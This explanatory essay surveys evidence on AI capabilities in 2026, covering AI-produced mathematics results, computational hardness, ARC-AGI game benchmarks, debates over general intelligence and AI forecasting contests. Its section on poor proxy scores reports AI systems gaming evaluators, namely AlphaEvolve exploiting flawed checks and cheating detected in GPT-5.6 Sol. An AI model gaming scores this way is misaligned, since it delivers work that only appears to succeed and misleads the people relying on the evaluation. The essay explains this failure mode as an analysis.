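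A 9% success rate is respectable for research problems, and no mathematician has the time or the range of knowledge to attempt 4,000 of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If the failures took as long, the whole effort used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each group of results. That is less than a typical working week, and many mathematicians would be delighted to solve an open problem in that time.

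The rate is weaker evidence about breadth. The model produced nothing worth publishing on about 90% of the problems, and nobody knows how a group of specialists would have done on the same list. OpenAI also chose the list, so a different one could have given a much higher or lower rate. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians who advise the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

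A low success rate is also much less of a problem in mathematics than elsewhere, because a checker can identify the successes. If an AI lawyer gave good advice in 9% of cases and nobody could tell which, the advice would be worthless. The release shows breadth across mathematics, but its method doesn't carry over to fields without an easy and reliable test.

### What computational hardness forbids

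Some problems seem too large to solve by checking every possible answer. A travelling salesman, for example, has to visit 30 cities and return to the first by the shortest route. With the starting city fixed, the other 29 can be visited in 29! orders. This counts each route twice, once in each direction, so there are 29! ÷ 2 ≈ 4.4×10³⁰ tours. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them a second, a rate that only the largest supercomputers could approach, would take about 140,000 years.

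In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method for finding the shortest tour without checking every one. If a salesman has visited a certain ten cities and is now in Lyon, the best way to continue doesn't depend on the order of the earlier visits. The program therefore stores only the shortest route through each set of cities to each possible last city. This takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. In the table, this method runs on a computer a billion times slower.

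| Cities | Checking every tour, 10¹⁸ a second | Held and Karp's method, 10⁹ steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.06 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 30 | 140,000 years | 16 minutes |
| 40 | 3×10²⁰ years | 20 days |
| 60 | 2×10⁵⁴ years | 130,000 years |

The better algorithm helps far more than the better computer, but it too eventually takes impossibly long to run. Other methods can solve much larger problems on typical maps by proving that whole families of tours cannot contain the best one. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists.

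Computer scientists describe this kind of difficulty with two classes of problem. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Whether a map has a tour shorter than 5,000 kilometres is in NP, because anyone given such a tour can add up its distances.

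A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, so if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can find the shortest tour of every possible map in polynomial time. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026).

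Even if P and NP are different, NP-hardness only rules out an algorithm that is always exact and always fast. It still allows algorithms that solve most practical cases quickly, that are fast on maps with a helpful structure, or that find good approximations. When the direct road between two cities is never longer than a detour, a method from the 1970s quickly finds a tour at most 50% longer than the best one, and practical methods usually come within a few per cent.

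These limits apply to people as well as machines. No one has shown that a human brain can solve NP-hard problems efficiently, and people, like computers, find good tours by using rules of thumb. NP-hardness therefore limits how well an AI can ever perform, but it gives no reason to expect people to stay ahead. It also leaves plenty of room for improvement, as AlphaEvolve improved FM Logistic's routes by a tenth even though they were already heavily optimised.

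### Supposed limits that were only conjectures

Many other apparent limits have never been proved. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 3 and 4 do. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two others that cancel it. It starts with the smallest and largest of the others, then repeatedly replaces the larger with the next one down if the total is too high, or the smaller with the next one up if the total is too low. For a list of n numbers, each search takes about n steps, so the whole method takes about n².

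For decades, researchers managed only slight improvements that left the exponent at 2. They came to assume that no algorithm could lower it, and called this the 3SUM hypothesis. A similar hypothesis sets the exponent at 3 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. Researchers then used reductions, which convert one problem into another, to show that many other problems could not have faster algorithms if these hypotheses were true.

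*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with algorithms whose exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm and checked the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm.

Known reductions had already turned both problems into one about triangles in a network. For each of many chosen pairs of points, the algorithm has to count the other points that connect to both. Matrix multiplication gives the answer for every pair at once, including unwanted pairs, while counting for one pair at a time repeats a lot of work. The new algorithm starts from a matrix method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out operations that contribute only to unwanted answers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams,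 two leading specialists, had tried similar approaches with other matrix methods and failed, so in this case AI went beyond them.

The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, n² is 10¹⁸ steps and n^1.9992 is about 9.84×10¹⁷. This saves 1.6% if each step takes as long as before, but the new algorithm is much more complicated, so it would almost certainly be slower. To halve the number of steps, n would have to be 2¹²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁷⁶, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (around 10⁸⁰).

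The result matters more for what it shows about the evidence, since experts had concluded from decades without progress that the exponents were fixed, and a single new idea proved them wrong. The reductions that had made other problems look hard now convert the new algorithm into faster algorithms for those problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list improvements for comparing tree-shaped data and for several network problems. The result doesn't affect P versus NP, since 3SUM and APSP were already in P. It also doesn't refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a similar assumption about logical formulas. Proofs that restricted types of algorithm need about n² steps to solve 3SUM remain valid, because the new algorithm isn't one of those types.

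In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to an old problem in linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and all the constraints are simple sums. A bakery, for example, might use it to maximise profit from bread and cakes with limited flour and oven time. Polynomial-time algorithms had existed since 1979, but their number of steps depended on how many digits the numbers had. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of quantities and constraints. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), by the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts, describes this as one of the two big open problems in the field.

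The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI disproved in the same release. The possible plans in a linear program form a many-sided solid, and the popular simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best corner. The conjecture was that a fairly short path along the edges joins any two corners. Because this is false, some solids have no short path for the simplex method to follow, however it chooses each edge. In the same week, AI found a faster type of algorithm for linear programming and established a limit on another. Neither result is likely to change everyday planning soon, because existing software already solves linear programs with millions of quantities.

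### When the score is a poor proxy for the goal

A search looks for solutions that raise the evaluator's score, even where the evaluator is wrong. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator without solving the problem. For example, if a curve must never fall below zero but the evaluator tests it at only 1,000 points, the search may find a curve that gets an excellent score but dips below zero between those points. The cheating that METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol was similar because a program also scored that work.

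The more candidates a system tests, the more likely it is to find such a flaw. If one proposal in 10,000 exploits a bug that gives a perfect score, a person who tries 50 ideas has a 0.5% chance of encountering it, while a system that tries 50,000 has a 99.3% chance. If the system does find it, it will keep that proposal as its best. An evaluator that worked well for years when people were proposing the ideas can therefore fail within a day of automated search.

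An exact checker removes much of this risk for a mathematical proof, although someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the intended one. Businesses and public services rarely have such an exact check. If a hospital scored its surgery schedule only by the number of operations, it would get a schedule full of short, easy operations. Adding a penalty for each wait that exceeds a target would help, but the search might then postpone every patient who had already missed the target, because delaying them further would not change the score.

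Google DeepMind's engineers can at least read the rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for Google's data centres and look for side effects. Setting the goal takes longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting how solutions were scored until the system produced valid ones.

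## Switching between domains and learning unfamiliar tasks

People often start a job without the problem statement and scoring rule that a program gets in an optimisation contest, and they may switch between a dozen kinds of task in a morning. Switching between familiar tasks and learning an unfamiliar one are separate abilities. Language models switch between familiar domains with almost no difficulty. They were very bad at learning unfamiliar games until mid-2026, but the best ones now need fewer moves than people do.

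### What switching costs people

In 1995 the psychologists Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed volunteers pairs of characters such as G7. One task was to say whether the digit was odd or even, and the other was to say whether the letter was a consonant or vowel. The task changed on every second trial, so the volunteers always knew which task was next. They were still slower on the first trial after each change, typically by around a fifth of a second in experiments of this kind.

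A longer pause before the next pair reduced the slowdown from switching, but extending the pause beyond about 0.6 seconds didn't help further. Even with 1.2 seconds to prepare, volunteers were noticeably slower on the first trial after a switch, though not on later ones. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can't fully prepare for a task until they see the material.

If each switch takes a fifth of a second, a worker who switches 300 times a day loses one minute. In real work, people probably lose more time remembering where they left off, which these experiments leave out.

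### Whether models pay a similar cost

A language model calculates each reply from the text in its context window, so it doesn't have to disengage from one task before starting another. It can answer a question about tax right after a French lesson without extra preparation, but the lesson is still in the window and can affect the answer.

In *LLM Task Interference* (2024), Gupta and colleagues tested whether a conversation about one task changes a model's accuracy on another. Many of the 15 task switches they tried, across five datasets, significantly reduced accuracy. The models they tested are now old, and current ones may be less affected. Long inputs also make models less reliable when the task stays the same, so switching tasks may not explain every drop in accuracy in a long conversation. A user can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation, but people can't clear earlier work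 from their own memory when they switch tasks.

### One model's knowledge and one person's

Experts know much less outside their own fields. In 2023 Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. Random guessing would score 25%.

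By mid-2026 a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for a small fraction of a cent per question. The same general-purpose models do well on very different work. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on tests of scientific research workflows, interactive 3D scene building and robot planning. It came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on factual knowledge and a set of hard physics problems.

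Those rankings compare models with each other, so they don't show how many specialists Astra would beat. Still, no individual could be an expert in all these fields, so a model's advantage in breadth over any one person is hard to dispute. A university has similar breadth, but its members have to find the right colleague and explain the problem.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that tests of skill alone measure intelligence poorly, because a developer can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones.

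Suppose two players reach the same skill level at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, unless that player already knew a nearly identical game.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) to measure this. The puzzles avoid language and cultural knowledge, and rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical and that things fall. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Here is an invented example:

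1. In the first pair, the input has three green shapes and one yellow cell. In the output, the largest shape has turned yellow.
2. In the second pair, a small shape turns yellow, so size can't be the rule. In both pairs, the shape that changed was the one nearest the yellow cell.
3. The test input has a red cell instead of a yellow one. The solver has to guess that the nearest shape takes the colour of the single cell.
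4. The solver draws the complete output grid. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

A second version, ARC-AGI-2, uses the same format but combines more rules, and takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. When it appeared in March 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 3%, while people averaged 60%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced that the new winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

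### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the format. The player sees a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen explains the rules or the goal. A game might go like this:

1. The screen shows a small orange square, some grey walls and a hollow purple frame. The player presses each key once and finds that four of them move the square.
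2. The square crosses a white patch and a wall disappears, so the patch is probably a switch.
3. The player moves the square into the purple frame and the level ends. That must have been the goal.
4. The next level has two switches, and each closes the wall that the other opens. The player has to work out an order before moving.
5. Later levels combine these rules with new ones, such as a second square that mirrors every move.

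The game waits for each move, so fast reflexes don't help. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, compared with people who had also never seen the game:

score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A cap limits the reward for beating the human baseline. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. If an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%.

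### The people behind the baseline

The foundation tested members of the public in person and did not select them for skill at puzzles. The technical report counts 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458. Ten people tried each game. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system for playing such games, reports that sessions lasted 90 minutes, with a hard limit of 30 minutes per game. Participants earned $115 a session plus $5 for every game they completed.

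ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it kept a game if at least two of the ten people finished it, so as many as eight could have failed. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study of one set of the original puzzles. For 99% of those puzzles, at least one of ten online workers found the solution, but the average worker solved only 64%.

The baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. This excludes people who gave up, so on the hardest levels the remaining players are probably better than average. A person who finished every level with 1.5 times the median number of actions would score 44%. An AI that scores 100% has therefore done much better than a typical member of the public.

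### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The table shows scores on 55 games that the foundation keeps private. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses the developer's own software, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long.

| When tested or reported, 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
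| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November to December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The early models failed levels as well as wasting moves. The foundation stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. A model that finished every level on its last permitted action would score (1/5)², or 4%, so a model that scored 0.5% completed few levels beyond the easy ones.

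GPT-6 Astra completed the games, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in OpenAI's setup, it also beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Once a model had worked out the rules, it generally played about as efficiently as people or better, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

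Much of the difference between the two columns comes from how the test handles memory. OpenAI noticed this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on the test although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

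The developer's setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard setup is better for comparing models with each other. ARC Prize also thinks that a truly general AI should manage with its own notes, and by that measure the best model still misses about a fifth of the available score.

The games in the table are private, and scores on the 25 public games are much less informative. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised weak scores on the public games to 99% with software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. Such software can help with some games and be useless for others. In the foundation's trials, one research team's software raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant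 of one game and left it at 0% on another.

### How unfamiliar the games really are

A developer could also train a model on millions of similar games. The private games would then be much less novel to the model than to a person, and by Chollet's definition its score would be a weaker measure of its intelligence. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the earlier puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual numbering of colours, which nobody had mentioned to it.

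The foundation tried to prevent this with ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games different from the public ones and requiring every new game to differ from existing video games. These precautions make it unlikely that memorising particular games explains the results. However, the models may still have practised working out the rules of games in general, and OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. Many of the human participants will also have had practice from years of playing video games.

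Even so, the results weaken the claim in the *ARC-AGI-3* report that AI reasoning depends on domain knowledge and exact feedback on correctness, and that even the latest models had "limited ability to cover novel domains". Within six months, GPT-6 Astra had learned 55 private games without instructions. A game is still a verifiable task because it signals when a level ends, but the model had to discover what caused the signal.

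The AI costs more than the people it beats. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or $342 per game. A person cost about $12.78 per attempt plus $5 for finishing, so the AI cost roughly 19 times as much as a successful human attempt. If only half the human attempts succeeded, each completed game would cost about $31 and the ratio would fall to 11. Reducing Astra's reasoning didn't save money in the standard setup. With reasoning off, it scored 35.2% and cost almost twice as much as at full effort, perhaps because it needed many more moves.

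ARC Prize doesn't consider the result proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. An apprentice electrician or a new teacher has to learn from rare, ambiguous and sometimes misleading feedback. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

### A profile of ten abilities

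In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They used a long-established theory of human intelligence to divide this into ten abilities, each worth up to ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
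| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total of 57 depends on giving every ability the same weight, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to a particular goal. The scores for each ability are more useful. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows as a way of working around the memory weakness.

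Current models would presumably score higher on several rows, including on-the-spot reasoning, given the results on ARC-AGI-3. The zero for storage is harder to improve by ordinary training. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so a model that is shown how a company handles refunds on Monday has the same parameters on Tuesday.

### Learning on the job

An agent can keep what it learns in its context window, in files or in its parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that relies on the first two. Each agent tries a short batch of actions to test an idea about the game. It then records in files the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any useful scripts, so they remain available after its context window fills up. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard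 without any training on the test games.

Models can also store a skill as software. In a setup that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols' movements, and it checked its predictions against the screen. By the end, these programs played the game, though the model's parameters had not changed.

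Files work well for rules, facts and procedures, but probably less well for skills that people can't easily put into words, such as hearing that an engine is about to fail. Once the files outgrow the context window, the agent has to search them and might not know what to look for. An experienced employee usually remembers a relevant case without deciding to search for it.

The alternative is to keep training the model on its own work. This is difficult because a network uses the same parameters for many skills. If a network that can identify wasps trains only on beetles, the parameter changes that help with beetles can destroy its ability to identify wasps, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces the damage but makes training slower and more expensive. A company would also have to prevent one customer's secrets from reaching another through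 the shared model.

Solving these problems would give AI a large advantage over people, because developers could copy what one agent learned to all the others. A surgeon can pass on only part of what they learned in 30 years of practice. For now, the ARC-AGI-3 results show learning that lasts for a single game, but a long career requires building on thousands of such episodes.

### Are people general?

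Some researchers argue that even people lack general intelligence, so AI developers should stop aiming for it. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, hold that evolution made people good at a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival. In their view, people seem general only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Even Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the best chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer.

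Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, gives more examples of limits on human ability. People find reasonably short routes through a set of points but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. They can't picture four dimensions, and they can't tell whether someone smokes from a photograph of their retina, though a neural network can.

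LeCun's own example is the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If a device had scrambled their order since infancy, the brain would receive the same information but would never learn to see as well as it otherwise would. The brain's wiring assumes that neighbouring fibres carry signals from neighbouring points. The convolutional networks that read mammograms make the same assumption, so scrambling the pixels would ruin their performance too. A network that connects every pixel to every neuron wouldn't be affected, but it learns less efficiently from normal pictures.

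Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Universal intelligence means performing well in every computable environment. Hassabis argues that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, like an idealised computer called a Turing machine. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

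Neither argument settles much. An ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, so this property doesn't distinguish a brain from a machine that has learned nothing. As for the second argument, a tiny fraction of all possible problems may include every problem worth solving. For example, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, strings of 20 bits, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules that answer yes or no to each string. Nearly all of these rules are random lists that nobody could describe much more briefly than by writing out every answer, so people's inability to learn them is a weak reason to call people specialised.

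The optic nerve and longest-route tasks are better evidence, because people struggle with them despite their simple structure. They show that human learning has particular strengths and weaknesses, but not that its range is narrow, since the same kind of brain has learned to do surgery, write operas and fly helicopters.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997. Suppose an algorithm tries m different candidates from a finite set and sees a score for each. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂:

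Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a possible way of assigning scores to the candidates, d is the sequence of scores the algorithm obtains, and P is the probability of obtaining it. The sum covers every possible f. Averaged over all of them, all algorithms do equally well, including random search.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box may or may not contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box a player opens first, it contains a coin in four of the eight, and any two boxes contain at least one coin between them in six of the eight. Opening one box gives the player no information about the others, so no strategy for choosing boxes can help.

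Now suppose that coins always fill the boxes from the right. Only four arrangements remain, with zero, one, two or three coins. The right-hand box contains a coin in three of the four and the left-hand box in only one, so it's better to start on the right. With 100 boxes, only 101 of about 1.3×10³⁰ arrangements follow this pattern. The average over the rest is irrelevant to a player who only ever meets these 101.

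The theorem therefore supports one of Goldfeder and colleagues' claims, that no system can be good at every possible task. It doesn't show that specialists beat generalists, because a specialist also does no better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm needs assumptions that fit its problems, but those assumptions can be broad, such as that nearby things affect each other or that the same causes have the same effects. Chollet, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, similarly argues that the theorem weights all possible problems equally, while our universe contains a very particular selection of them. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but the theorem would still apply, because a program that chooses is itself an algorithm.

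Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that finite energy favours specialists is stronger, but its importance depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units of training to learn, and 80 of those units go into skills that all ten need, such as reading and arithmetic. Ten specialists would need 1,000 units, while one generalist would need 80 + 10 × 20 = 280. A developer with 280 units who cared about only one task would still do better to use them all on that task.

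Specialised AI systems lead in some fields. The best weather models and driverless cars are purpose-built and learn from information largely missing from text and code. Mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games seem to have more in common, and general-purpose models have done very well at all three. Faisal reports that the winning entry in a competition for systems built for ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but the comparison is uneven because competitors had to work offline on limited hardware.

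General superiority concerns only the tasks people do, which are far fewer than all possible tasks. A general model could also build or use a specialised system when a task required one, as Astra did when it wrote separate programs for routes, combat and patrols. Goldfeder and colleagues would probably call such a model adaptable rather than general, but it could still outperform people at nearly everything they do.

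## Forecasting world events against professional forecasters

An election or a war has no fixed rules and happens only once. To forecast one, a person or an AI system has to use news reports, the frequency of similar past events and a general sense of how the world works to judge how likely an outcome is. The best AI forecasters have recently caught up with professionals. Researchers had made opposite predictions about whether AI would then pull ahead.

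Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, argued that the world's unpredictability need not soon stop extra intelligence from being useful, because people need not be close to the limits of prediction. Sotala accepted that such limits are real, since looking a little further ahead can take vastly more data and computing, as it does with the weather. But superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, were more accurate 300 days before an event than other forecasters were at 100 days.

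This comparison shows that most people are well short of the limit, but superforecasters could still be close to it. Sotala also cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which listed weather forecasters among the professionals who perform well, and intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters repeat the same task and quickly find out whether they were right. Analysts rarely get that kind of feedback, so even experienced ones may have a lot of room to improve.

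Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They would be right if good teams already predict nearly everything that can be predicted and the rest is chance.

### How forecasts are scored

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't wrong if it fails to happen, so judges have to score many forecasts together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

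Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Here are two forecasters on five invented questions:

| Question | Happened? | Bold forecaster | Penalty | Cautious forecaster | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the ceasefire last until June? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
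| Will the prime minister resign? | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Will oil pass $120 a barrel? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Will parliament approve the treaty? | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Will a strike close the port? | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.112 | | 0.104 |

The bold forecaster was closer on four questions out of five but lost overall because of one bad miss.

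Chance limits how low a forecaster's expected penalty can go. If the best possible reading of the evidence gives an event a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and any other forecast does worse on average. Two forecasters who both reached this minimum would tie, even if one were much more intelligent.

### From 25th place to first

Each season, the forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots (AI systems that forecast automatically). Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) quotes a press report that the best bot came 25th in one 2025 contest and eighth out of 549 in the next. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

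Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won for the first time in September 2026. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that second place also went to an AI.

A Cup has only about 50 or 60 questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. Most entrants are amateurs, and many answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026, which put it in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, in the bottom half of that group.

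### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus also compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, which is a much better human baseline. It combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

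A score of −20 means, for example, that the professionals gave a 70% probability to the outcome that occurred and the bots gave it 57%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
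| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson (2026) reports for the latest score in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The summer result is a statistical tie, but it is also compatible with a lead of about six points for either side. It is much more certain that the gap has narrowed since 2025, because the intervals for spring 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart.

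In spring 2026 the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were close. The bots were slightly ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on the others, though both groups of questions were small.

Individual professionals still have an advantage over individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in spring. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

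### ForecastBench and its old human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its dataset questions come from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

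Cassi AI built the best system. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, that figure was about 15%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

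The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would do on later questions. It says these estimates become less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but it cites a large randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

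A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd is unfair. Both points are reasonable. Taking a median removes many individual mistakes, but it can't replace a discussion in which one forecaster points out a fact the others missed. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams, so ForecastBench is a weaker test of it than Metaculus.

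### Copied prices

On market questions, ForecastBench gives AI systems the current price, which is the crowd's forecast, so a system can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared every entrant with the price. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and a program that simply copied the price would have beaten at least 442 of them (84%). None had demonstrably beaten the price after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, if all 527 were only as good as the price, about 26 would seem to beat it by luck at the usual 5% threshold.

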